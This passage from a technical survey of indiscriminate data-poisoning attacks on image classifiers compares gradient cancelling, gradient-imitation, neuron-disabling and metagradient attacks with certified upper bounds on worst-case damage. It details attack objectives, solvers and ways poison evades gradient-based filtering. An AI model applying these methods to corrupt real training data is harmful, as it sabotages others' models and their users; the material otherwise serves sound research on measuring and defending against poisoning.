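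For small changes, the gain is roughly the inner product of $a$ with the gradient. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the best change is a step of length $r$ in the direction of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, changing each weight of a ResNet-34 by 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient cut accuracy from 94.3% to 36.1%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The attacker therefore still has to choose a loss in the first step. If they find the target by maximising cross-entropy, points that the model confidently misclassifies dominate the gradient, just as they do in a direct attack. The attacker could maximise a capped loss or minimise reverse cross-entropy instead, but Lu and colleagues do not compare targets found with different losses. They generate several candidate targets with different limits on the weight change, and choose among the feasible ones by accuracy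 on validation data. Accuracy works for this choice, even though it has no useful gradient, because comparing a few models doesn't require one.

A single gradient step isn't always the best way to find bad weights. On MNIST, when the relative change to the weights was 0.1, random changes lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 percentage points, while gradient-guided changes lowered it by only 0.44. At a relative change of 1, gradient-guided changes lowered accuracy by 86.15 points and random ones by 79.87.

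The direction in which the weights change matters at least as much as the size of the change. TGDA changed the weights of the same network by a relative distance of 0.74 and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights directly, with a change of only 0.5, lowered it by 24.78 points. Either TGDA failed to find much more effective poison, or no poison could have produced the directly written weights at a 3% budget.

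### Which weights poisoning can reach

For two-class logistic regression without a penalty on the weights, Lu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the budget needed to reach a given target. Write each label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let $t = y \, (w \cdot x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the model is right. The loss on a point is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_w \ell = -\frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{t}}$$

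Training can stop at $w$ only if $g(D_{tr}) + \varepsilon \, g(D_p) = 0$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $w$ turns this condition on many weights into a condition on one number:

$$w \cdot g(D_{tr}) = \varepsilon \times \text{average over the poison of } \frac{t}{1 + e^{t}}$$

The left side measures how fast the clean loss rises as the weights are scaled up. If it is positive, the clean data push the victim towards smaller weights, and the poison has to counteract this.

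A poisoned point can do this only if the target model classifies it correctly, since $t/(1+e^t)$ is negative otherwise. But the push also fades if the target model is very confident about the point. It peaks at about 0.28, when $t$ is about 1.28 and the model gives the point's label a probability of about 0.78. However extreme the poison, the right side therefore can't exceed $0.28\,\varepsilon$, and the target is out of reach if

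$$\varepsilon < \frac{w \cdot g(D_{tr})}{0.28}$$

Suppose a target model classifies 90 of 100 clean points correctly with a margin of 2.9, and misclassifies the other ten with a margin of −2.9. The correctly classified points contribute about −0.14 to the inner product and the misclassified ones about 0.28, for a total of 0.14. The threshold is $0.14/0.28 = 0.5$, so the attacker needs about half as many poisoned points as clean ones. With a budget of 3%, the attacker can reach only targets whose inner product is at most 0.0084.

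If the attacker halves every weight in the target, the predictions stay the same, but the margins shrink to 1.45 and −1.45, and the inner product falls to about −0.13. Because the inner product is negative, the threshold is zero. The original target was overconfident, giving its answers a probability of about 95% while being right 90% of the time. Clean data push the weights toward lower confidence, and the poison has to offset that push even though the extra confidence causes no additional mistakes.

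This gives the attacker another reason to be wary of maximising cross-entropy in the first step. Making an overconfident model more confident in its mistakes raises its loss, but also makes the target harder to reach. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of a logistic-regression target on MNIST, its threshold fell from 115% to 54%, and the accuracy drop caused by 3% added poison rose from 22.97 points to 44.11. For a convolutional network, the threshold fell from 98% to 42% and the drop rose from 9.55 points to 12.03.

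For two-class logistic regression, a budget above the threshold is also sufficient to reach the target, at least in principle, if the poisoned points can have any features. But the required features may be extreme, growing roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks. If the points must stay within a normal range, the target may be unreachable even with a budget above the threshold.

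A larger change to the weights usually produces a worse model, but it also raises the threshold. Before attacking, the attacker can compute the threshold for each candidate target and discard those whose threshold exceeds the budget. Lu and colleagues then run gradient cancelling on each remaining target, using a budget close to its threshold, and keep the targets for which the objective falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. From these, they choose the one that does the most damage on validation data.

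The threshold is only a necessary condition for a deep network. Its derivation uses only the last layer, but the gradients of all the earlier layers must cancel too. Even in the last layer, the inner product reduces a matrix of conditions to a single number. And even if every gradient cancels, training could still move away from the target after a tiny disturbance, or the target could be one of many stopping points that the victim never reaches when training from scratch.

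More classes also weaken the condition. One poisoned point can push by at most 0.28 with two classes, about 1.10 with ten and 3.15 with 200, so the provable threshold is about four times lower with ten classes than with two, and about eleven times lower with 200. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class figure because it predicted their results better.

### The 2023 results

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points for poison added to the clean data. "Target" is the drop from overwriting the weights directly. The table lists the two-class threshold as a poisoning fraction, followed by the drop gradient cancelling achieved at that fraction.

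| Dataset and model | Target | 3% poison | 10% | 100% | Threshold | Drop at threshold | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 115% | 69.66 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, dense network | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 248% | 19.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 98% | 23.77 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 129% | 19.98 | 5.54 |
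| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 108% | 22.79 | 4.42 |

At 3% poisoning, gradient cancelling did about two and a half times as much damage as TGDA on CIFAR-10 and three times as much on TinyImageNet. On both datasets, it did most of the damage done by overwriting the weights directly. Even after allowing for the number of classes, the provable thresholds for reaching the target exactly are about 33% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for TinyImageNet, so 3% was too little for either. Poisoning below the threshold can still cost a victim a lot of accuracy by moving its parameters part of the way to the target.

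The attacks differ from TGDA in both their objective and their solver. An experiment by Lu and colleagues helps to separate the effects of the two. They used the weights of models that TGDA had damaged with a 100% budget as targets for gradient cancelling. The table compares these targets with ones found by changing the weights directly, using the same solver, victim and budget within each pair of columns.

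| MNIST model | TGDA's weights as target, 3% | Directly changed weights as target, 3% | TGDA's weights as target, 100% | Directly changed weights as target, 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 2.66 | 22.97 | 5.53 | 67.01 |
| Dense network | 1.39 | 6.10 | 4.99 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 9.55 | 4.68 | 23.80 |

Changing only the target made the attack between two and twelve times as damaging. When gradient cancelling targeted TGDA's weights with a 100% budget, it did slightly less damage than TGDA itself, which had lowered accuracy by 8.97, 5.49 and 4.76 points on the three models. On MNIST, then, most of gradient cancelling's advantage seems to come from targeting worse weights rather than from a better way of reaching them.

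Part of the damage also depends on poison inputs outside the range of the clean training data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the convolutional network's accuracy drop at 3% poisoning fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, the dense network's fell from 6.10 to 3.25, and logistic regression's fell by about half. The clipped attack still did much more damage than TGDA. It was also harder to filter. A defence that removes points with unusual gradients recovered 4.00 of the 9.55 points lost to unclipped poison, but only 1.51 of the 5.87 lost to clipped poison. The paper gives no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, where clipping would probably reduce the damage as well.

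The attack was about equally effective whether the attacker added training points or replaced existing ones. Replacing about 3% of the MNIST training set, chosen at random, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.62 percentage points, compared with 9.55 for adding the same share.

### When the victim trains only the last layer

Many practitioners no longer train a whole network. They download a feature extractor, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into lists of numbers, and train only a linear classifier on its output. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, adapted gradient cancelling to this case. If $f$ is the frozen extractor and $\hat{\omega}$ the target parameters of the linear classifier, the objective becomes

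$$\min_{D_p} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert \nabla_\omega \mathcal{L}(f(D_{tr}), \hat{\omega}) + \varepsilon \, \nabla_\omega \mathcal{L}(f(D_p), \hat{\omega}) \rVert^2$$

The attacker only has to cancel the gradient of the last layer, because nothing else changes during training. The first step is also simpler, because the attacker searches only for bad values of $\omega$.

An attacker who could insert features directly, without having to produce images, could do almost as much damage as the target parameters. On CIFAR-10, with an extractor trained on the same images, the target parameters lowered accuracy by 36.71 points, and 3% of poisoned features lowered it by 36.61. But an attacker who publishes images needs ones that the extractor turns into those features. Optimising the images directly, with no limit on pixel values, lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, but the images were meaningless noise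 with values about 100 times the normal size. When Lu and colleagues required normal pixel values and added a penalty for straying from the original images, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points.

They improved on this by treating the features as a separate unknown. Let $Z$ be the desired poisoned features and $D_0$ the clean images that the attacker starts from. The objective is then

$$\min_{D_p, Z} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert g + \varepsilon \, \nabla_\omega \mathcal{L}(Z, \hat{\omega}) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \, \lVert f(D_p) - Z \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \, \lVert D_p - D_0 \rVert^2$$

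where $g$ is the clean gradient at $\hat{\omega}$. The first term makes the features cancel that gradient, the second makes the images produce the features, and the third keeps the images close to clean ones. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the balance. In practice, the attacker first finds $Z$ and then, in the "feature matching" version of the attack, adjusts the images to match it. For each poisoned feature, the attacker starts from the clean image whose features are closest.

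The table shows the drops in accuracy at a 3% budget. In the transfer setting, the extractor was trained on ImageNet, and the victim trained the classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10 | Extractor trained on ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images optimised directly, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images optimised directly, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
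| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | not tested | 7.21 |

About 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop fell from 21.53 points to 7.21. Weakening the penalty for differing from clean images made the attack stronger, but also made the poisoned images noisier and easier to spot. With the CIFAR-10 extractor, lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.1 doubled the drop to 12.44 points, but pixel values rose to about three times their normal size.

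With the same target and cancelling condition, the attack causes a drop of almost 37 points when the attacker controls the features, but only a few points when the attacker has to produce normal-looking images. The image requirement therefore limits the attack in this setting, rather than the choice of objective.

### Imitating a harmful gradient at every step

An attacker can also aim for a harmful gradient without choosing target parameters. In distributed training, several computers calculate gradients and send them to a server that updates the model. A dishonest participant can easily ruin training by sending an invented gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) investigates whether an attacker who can only send data could do the same by constructing images whose real gradient resembles the harmful one.

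Their attacker has unusually broad access. The attacker knows the update rule and the model's current weights at every training step, and inserts freshly made poison into every batch. The attacker can't see the clean examples in the batch, but has other data from the same distribution. The poison images must have valid pixel values from 0 to 255 but needn't look like real photographs, and the attacker can choose their labels. The budget $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of each batch, so 1% means one image in a hundred at every step, not a fixed 1% of the training data.

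The attacks imitate three different gradients. Let $g^a$ be the average clean gradient (estimated on the attacker's own data), $g^p$ be the poison's average gradient, and $g^{a \cup p}$ be their weighted average.

| Attack | Intended effect | Quantity the attacker minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Reverse the training step, so that clean loss rises | $\cos(g^{a \cup p}, g^a)$ |
| Orthogonal gradient | Stall training | $\cos^2(g^{a \cup p}, g^a)$ |
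| Little is Enough | Shift each weight's gradient by a multiple of its normal spread | $\lVert g^p - (g^a - z\sigma) \rVert^2$ |

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each entry of the gradient across clean examples, and the attacker chooses the multiple $z$ to shift the combined update as much as possible. Gradient ascent is closest to maximising the clean loss, but it needs poison with a very large gradient. If the poison makes up 1% of the batch, its gradient must point opposite to the average clean gradient and be more than 99 times as long to reverse the step.

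Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent. When the attacker could send invented gradients, all three attacks used a 1% budget to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. When the attacker had to send images instead, with the same budget, gradient ascent and orthogonal gradient at most slowed training slightly, but Little is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs. The paper bases its claim that as little as 1% poison can reduce accuracy to random guessing on those runs.

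The three attacks use the same victim and budget, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of gradient to imitate matters. However, the objectives differ in more than direction, since the two cosine objectives measure only the angle of the combined gradient, while Little is Enough also sets the length of the poison's gradient.

The result also depends heavily on the victim's optimiser. None of the attacks destroyed the model when the victim used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update. With 1% poison, Little is Enough lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20%, accuracy still reached 62.1%, though it took until epoch 22 instead of epoch 4 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The attack was also weaker when the poison had to stay close to real images, and when the victim used early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best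 point in training.

These results aren't comparable with the 3% drops from gradient cancelling, because here the attacker makes new poison for every batch and can respond to each change in the model. That is plausible for a participant in live, shared training, but not for most people who contribute to a dataset. An attacker who publishes images on the web prepares them once, without seeing the victim's weights, and the same images have to work throughout training.

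### Disabling parts of the network

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) returned to poison that the attacker prepares in advance, but aimed to cause a specific failure inside the network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient passes through it, and it may never recover.

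The first of their attacks changes only the order of the training data. At each position, the attacker tries the unused examples in a candidate pool and picks the one that makes the sum of a chosen layer's weights smallest after the update:

$$\min_i \; \sum_{a,b} \big(W^{(i)}\big)_{ab}$$

$W^{(i)}$ is the layer's weight matrix after training on example $i$. Lower weights make negative inputs to the next units more likely. This objective measures neither loss nor accuracy, so it leads to damage only if units that the network depends on become inactive. Placing 100 chosen examples at the start of MNIST's 60,000 examples lowered accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04% after five epochs.

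To make poison that works in any order, the attacker first puts a local copy of the model into a bad state, either by ordering the data in this way or by rearranging its weights. The attacker then computes the gradient for one digit class in that state and constructs images whose gradients point in the same direction:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_w \ell(\theta^*; \tilde{x}, c), \; g_c^*\big) + \lambda R(\tilde{x})$$

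Here $\theta^*$ is the bad state, $c$ the class, $g_c^*$ the gradient to imitate and $R$ a penalty that keeps the image smooth or otherwise natural. Unlike gradient cancelling, this objective doesn't make $\theta^*$ a point where training would stop. The victim starts from separate weights and shuffles the data, so the images aren't guaranteed to have the same gradients during its training.

Adding 200 such images with the same label (0.33% of the training set) left accuracy at about 86% to 88% after five epochs in most cases, compared with about 96% for clean training. But poison for some digits had little lasting effect. When Li and colleagues added 200 images for each of the ten digits, accuracy returned almost to normal despite ten times as much poison. Each result comes from a single run on a small network, and five epochs are too few to show whether the damaged models would have recovered.

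The experiments measured overall accuracy, not the number of inactive units, so they don't establish that the attack worked by disabling ReLUs. The size of the drop also doesn't show how broad the damage was, since a model that stopped recognising just one digit would also lose about ten percentage points.

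## How close attacks come to the worst case

An attack may do little damage because the attacker optimised the wrong quantity, because the solver found poor poison for the right quantity, or because no poison within the budget could do the network much harm. The attack's result can't show which explanation is correct, because it gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a certain amount of damage. If the two bounds are close, the attack is nearly as strong as possible. If they are far apart, a better attack may exist, or the upper bound may be higher than the damage any attacker could cause.

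### Differentiating through a whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues raised the lower bound on CIFAR-10 by improving the solver while keeping the objective simple. Their attacker maximises the average loss on clean validation images by following the gradient of that loss with respect to the poisoned examples. They call this gradient a metagradient because it is computed through a training run that itself consists of gradient steps. TGDA only estimates how the trained weights would respond to a change in the poison, whereas the metagradient is the exact derivative for the run that the attacker simulates.

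Back-gradient optimisation also works backwards through training, but its inventors applied it to runs of at most 200 steps. Longer runs create a memory problem, because the calculation needs the weights from every step, in reverse order. If training takes 10,000 steps, the attacker can save the weights at every hundredth step, which makes 100 checkpoints. To work backwards through the last 100 steps, the attacker retrains from the last checkpoint, keeps those 100 sets of weights until the calculation has used them, and then repeats the process from the previous checkpoint. The attacker never stores more than about 200 sets of weights, and the extra computation is roughly one more training run. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, divides the run in this way at several levels, so the storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to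 choose demonstrations for training robots, also reports that these checkpoints keep memory use practical.

The attacker repeatedly trains a model with the current poisoned examples, computes the metagradient, changes the examples to raise the validation loss, and moves any out-of-range pixel values back into the valid range. For 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, every pass adjusts about three million values.

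### Why the training procedure has to be smooth

An exact derivative can still be useless. Suppose the validation loss depends on one feature $x$ of the poison as

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The loss rises by about 1 when $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so the attacker should increase $x$. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. At those points, an attacker who follows the slope would decrease $x$ because of a ripple that changes the loss by only 0.01.

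Real training can behave like this, since a tiny change in one example may alter an early step and make the rest of the run go differently. *MAGIC* (2025) uses metagradients to predict how a model would change if its training data changed. It illustrates the problem by giving one training example slightly more weight. If the training procedure is smooth, the model's output changes steadily as the weight increases. Many standard training routines are not smooth, so the output may jump about, and no simple formula is likely to predict it.

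Engstrom and colleagues therefore measure smoothness and choose a training procedure that has more of it. They call the property metasmoothness. To estimate it, they pick a direction in which to change the training data and train three models: one on the original data, one after a small change in that direction, and one after twice the change. For each weight $j$ in the network, let $\Delta_j$ be its movement between the first model and the second, and $\Delta'_j$ its movement between the second and the third. The score is

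$$S = \sum_j c_j \, \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j) \, \operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_j)$$

where the coefficients $c_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for weights that moved more. If every weight keeps moving in the same direction, the score is 1. If weights with 80% of the total coefficient keep their direction and the others reverse, it is 0.6. A score near zero means that the first small change reveals little about the effect of the next one, so following the gradient is unlikely to help.

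Computing the score takes only three training runs, so an experimenter can compare many variants of a procedure before attacking any of them. The variants differ in details such as whether the network normalises its activations before or after its nonlinear functions. Smoothness lowered accuracy only slightly here, with the modified procedure reaching 92.4% on clean CIFAR-10 data, compared with 92.8% for a standard one.

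### The CIFAR-10 retest

With 1,000 of the 40,000 training images replaced, the attack cut accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 92.4% to 78%. The poisoned images had to have valid pixel values but didn't have to look natural. Engstrom and colleagues also ran gradient cancelling, which tries to steer training toward a chosen set of bad weights. Under the same limits, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

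Gradient cancelling did little damage in the test, but not because the network was robust to a 2.5% budget. Other poison within the same limits did more than fourteen times as much damage. Without a stronger attack for comparison, an accuracy drop of a point or two is therefore poor evidence that a deep network resists poisoning.

The metagradient attack used ordinary average loss with a better solver, and it beat gradient cancelling, which has a more elaborate objective. Average loss is therefore unlikely to explain why earlier attacks that used it were weak. But the comparison doesn't show that average loss is the better objective, or whether the objective or the solver made the difference, because the attacks also differed in what they could change. The metagradient attacker could optimise the labels of the poisoned examples, while gradient cancelling changes only their pixels. Wrong labels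 alone do little to deep networks, but they may do much more when the attacker optimises them together with the images. A cleaner test would hold the labels fixed, or use metagradients to steer the victim towards gradient cancelling's target weights.

The training recipe also differed from those of earlier studies, and Engstrom and colleagues had chosen it partly because it made their own attack easier to optimise. The paper gives the length of training as 12 epochs in one place and 18 in another, and length can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues poisoned MNIST with images built for one digit, accuracy stayed at 86–87% up to the fourth epoch and then rose to about 94–95% in the fifth. Stopping after the fourth epoch would have made the attack look much stronger.

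In 2023, gradient cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 14 points at a similar budget. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and their own to the earlier attack not being limited to valid pixel values. Other results on gradient cancelling give this explanation mixed support. Requiring normal-looking images removed over 90% of the damage when the victim trained only the last layer, but clipping the poison to the normal range removed less than 40% of it for a convolutional network on MNIST. The pixel limits could therefore account for the whole gap, but the new recipe may also have contributed.

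The same poison lowered accuracy by only 10.2 points, to 82.6%, under the standard training procedure. The drop may be smaller because the poison was fitted too closely to the smooth procedure, or because standard training is harder to damage. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the attacker never optimised poison against the standard procedure, where metagradients are less informative. The worst case for standard training could therefore be a drop smaller or larger than 14.4 points.

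### Later uses of metagradients

Later papers that use metagradients mostly apply them to other problems and don't repeat the CIFAR-10 attack. But they provide some evidence on whether optimised training data still works when the real training differs from the simulation.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) suggests that an attacker could optimise training examples on one network and use them against another. Canaries are examples that an auditor plants in a training set to test how much the finished model reveals about its data. Canaries optimised on a small ResNet with ordinary training still worked much better than ones drawn from the training set when used on larger networks whose training added noise to protect privacy. However, an auditor only has to detect that the model has seen the canaries, while an attacker has to worsen its answers on other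 images, which may be harder to transfer between networks.

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) trains a text generator so that a language model trained on its output will score well on a chosen measure. The method worked when it simulated the language model's training with Adam, but failed when it used plain gradient descent in the simulation, even if the real training later used Adam. A poisoner who simulates the wrong optimiser might fail in the same way, and the failure would not be evidence against the objective.

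*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes the most similar poisoning attack, which also differentiates through the training steps, replaces examples and optimises both their features and their labels. Its victim models predict numbers instead of classes, so the results provide little evidence about image networks.

### What a certificate measures

To prove an upper bound, a defender first has to define the damage. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give two definitions that suit broad damage. For $N$ clean inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, one is the average loss and the other is the share of errors:

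$$J_{\text{loss}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i, \theta), y_i\big) \qquad J_{\text{error}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i, \theta) \neq y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the second quantity is the average 0-1 loss. Sosnin and colleagues link the first definition with untargeted attacks and the second with targeted ones, where the attacker wants answers outside a "safe set". But the second definition also describes an indiscriminate attack if the true label is the only safe answer and the inputs are ordinary. An upper bound on the share of errors gives a lower bound on accuracy, called the certified accuracy.

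Limiting the number of errors does not limit the loss, because the loss on a single wrong answer can be arbitrarily high. Even a model with 100% accuracy can have a high loss. With ten classes, a correct answer needs a probability only slightly above 0.1, so the average cross-entropy could be almost 2.30.

In the other direction, a limit on the loss does restrict the errors, but usually not by much. A model can be wrong only if it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so every mistake adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the total cross-entropy. Therefore

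$$J_{\text{error}} \;\le\; \frac{J_{\text{loss}}}{\log 2}$$

A certificate that keeps the average cross-entropy below 0.2 allows an error rate of up to 29%, and one that keeps it below 0.7 allows an error rate of 100%. The general limit on the clean training loss, $(1+\varepsilon)\log K$, is never lower than $\log 2$, so it never rules out an error rate of 100% and doesn't help a defender who cares about accuracy.

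Once an attacker has produced some poison, anyone can train a model on it and measure both its loss and its accuracy. A single attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage by either measure, whichever one the attacker optimised.

Most certificates check each test input separately to see whether any allowed poisoning could change its prediction. This exaggerates the damage that a single attack can do across the test set. Suppose an attacker may flip one training label, and for each of ten test inputs, flipping a different label would cause a mistake. The certified accuracy is 0%, yet any actual attack causes only one mistake. A collective certificate avoids this by evaluating all the test inputs against the same poisoned dataset. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) computes both kinds of certificate for image classifiers that adapt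 a pretrained model using a few labelled examples. With four poisoned examples, using the collective certificate raised the certified accuracy from about 90% to 94%. Sosnin and colleagues concentrate on certificates for individual inputs because collective ones take more computation.

### Bounding every possible set of weights

Nobody can train a model on every dataset that an attacker might produce. Sosnin and colleagues instead compute a set $\Theta$ that is certain to contain all the weights the victim could end up with. If $M(\tilde D)$ stands for the weights that training produces from a poisoned dataset $\tilde D$, then

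$$\max_{\tilde D} J(M(\tilde D)) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

The fastest version of the method gives each weight an interval, which starts as a single number because the attacker can't change the starting weights. At each training step, the method works out the lowest and highest gradient that poison could cause for each weight and widens the interval to match. Training with these intervals usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

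The intervals are wider than they need to be for two reasons. The method finds the worst poison for each weight separately, although the attacker has to use the same poison for all of them. It also doesn't account for the way training shrinks earlier disturbances. In the earlier example, the victim finds the mean of 100 numbers, one of which can lie anywhere in a range of width 1, by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Each training step pulls the estimate a tenth of the way towards the mean, so any disturbance from earlier steps shrinks to 0.9 of its size. The interval method adds the width of the gradient's interval to the width of the weight's interval, so in its calculation the disturbance grows to 1.1 times its size.

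| Training steps | True range of the estimate | Width of the interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| 60 | 0.0100 | 3.0 |

After 60 steps, the interval is about 300 times too wide. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required either short training or large batches, where a fixed number of poisoned examples has less influence. The bounds are also looser for cross-entropy with several classes than for regression or two-class problems.

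The interval method's bounds were loose on a two-dimensional toy dataset of 128 points, where the victim was a support vector machine with ten weights and the attacker could flip one label. The widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7. An exact calculation gave a total of 15.3, and training on each of the 128 possible datasets confirmed that some label flip reaches each end of the exact ranges. More than 95% of the intervals' total width was therefore overestimation. But the intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute, while the exact ranges took 54 minutes.

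Larger experiments used only intervals. On household electricity data, for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the bound on squared error was still informative when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Wider or deeper networks had weaker guarantees. Another experiment used a small convolutional network that had already learned to tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of disease. Only its final dense layer was retrained to recognise a third kind, in batches of 6,000 scans. Once the attacker could change each pixel of about 500 scans per batch by slightly more than 2% of the brightness range, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before retraining, so the certificate no longer guaranteed that retraining helped. When the attacker could only change labels, the certified accuracy did not fall that far until at least 600 labels per batch could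 be changed.

Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort handwritten digits into ten classes. They reduced each image to 32 features and made three passes over the data, with one training step per pass.

### Exact answers for small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids loose bounds by writing the poison, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which examples the attacker changes and which test inputs the model gets wrong. The solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering its upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals that bound, the attack is the worst case. If the solver runs out of time first, the worst case lies between the two values.

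The attacker in this setting can maximise the number of test errors directly, because the solver doesn't need a gradient of the attacker's objective. It divides the possible attacks into groups and discards any group whose upper bound on test errors is too low. However, the solver has to represent the gradient of the victim's loss exactly at every training step, which is possible for the hinge loss and squared error but not for cross-entropy.

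Because the method is exact, it can only be used on very small problems. All the victim models were linear. The table lists the main experiments from both papers, and only the last two rows have exact bounds.

| Data | What the victim trained | Attacker's budget | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | One hidden layer, 50 units | Slight changes to as many as all examples | Squared error |
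| Handwritten digits | Linear classifier, 32 features | Label flips | Test errors |
| Retinal scans | Final dense layer of a small CNN | Up to 10% of each batch | Test errors |
| Driving videos | Dense layers of a steering network | Small changes to some steering angles | Squared error |
| Two-class toy data, 100 points | Linear classifier, 9 features | Up to 5 label flips | Test errors |
| Diabetes, 320 patients | Linear regression | Changes of up to 0.5 to 50 labels | Training loss over all steps |

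Within an hour, the solver proved that it had found the worst case on the toy data for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. For up to about four flips, a computer can retrain on every possible choice, since there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100. The number of ways to choose 1,000 images out of 40,000 has over 2,000 digits, not counting the possible changes to their pixels.

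In the diabetes experiment, the attacker maximised the training loss summed over all steps. The best attack made the loss oscillate and kept training from settling. This proves how much an attacker can disrupt training within that budget, but it doesn't bound the finished model's errors on new patients.

The experiments also show that improving the proof doesn't necessarily improve the attack. On a flower dataset with 80 training examples, eight of which the attacker could replace, tightening the formulation lowered the upper bound faster but hardly improved the attacks. Better attacks came from a separate search that swapped a few poisoned and clean labels at a time and quickly retrained the model on each candidate. The earlier, looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting of this study, so a certificate can be uninformative even on problems small enough to solve exactly.

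### The remaining gap on deep networks

None of these certificates covers a deep image network trained from scratch. In the largest networks certified, the victim retrained only the final dense layers, and the exact method has only been applied to linear models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that interval-style bounds become meaningless within a few training steps, especially with several classes. For the CIFAR-10 victim with 1,000 replaced images, the only upper bound on the accuracy drop is that accuracy can't fall below zero, so the worst possible drop is between 14.4 and 92.4 percentage points.

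Defenders can prove stronger guarantees if they change how the victim trains. In partition aggregation, the victim splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote. A flipped label affects only the network that trained on it. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the attacker has to change about $(n_1 - n_2)/2$ votes, and the standard certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to change each vote. With 600 votes for "cat" and 200 for "dog", the answer is safe against about 200 flips. On handwritten digits, an ensemble of 3,000 networks consistently gave stronger guarantees than Sosnin and colleagues' intervals, although training the ensemble took about 20 hours and computing the intervals took seconds.

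This kind of certificate can't cover more poisoned examples than half the number of networks, even if the vote is unanimous. To cover 1,000 poisoned images out of 40,000, the victim would need at least 2,000 networks, each trained on no more than 20 images. Such networks would be much less accurate even without poisoning.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues need fewer networks because they calculate how many flipped labels it takes to change each network's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, an ensemble of 10 networks with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more label flips than an ensemble of 1,000 networks with the standard certificate. Their exact calculation treats each network as infinitely wide, which makes its training equivalent to a simpler method they can analyse. It also covers only changes to labels, so it doesn't limit the damage from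 an attacker who can change pixels, as in the metagradient attack.

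## Objectives when the whole training set is altered

An attacker who alters every training image has no clean data to counteract, because the victim's model learns only from altered images. But the attacker has much less freedom with each image, because the label stays the same and no pixel may change by more than a small bound, usually 8 on the 0–255 scale.

The problem is also much larger. In CIFAR-10, the attacker can adjust all of the about 154 million numbers in the 50,000 training images. Researchers have therefore replaced the two-level problem with simpler objectives, several of which don't measure how much the poisoning harms the model's performance on clean data.

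### The substitute objectives

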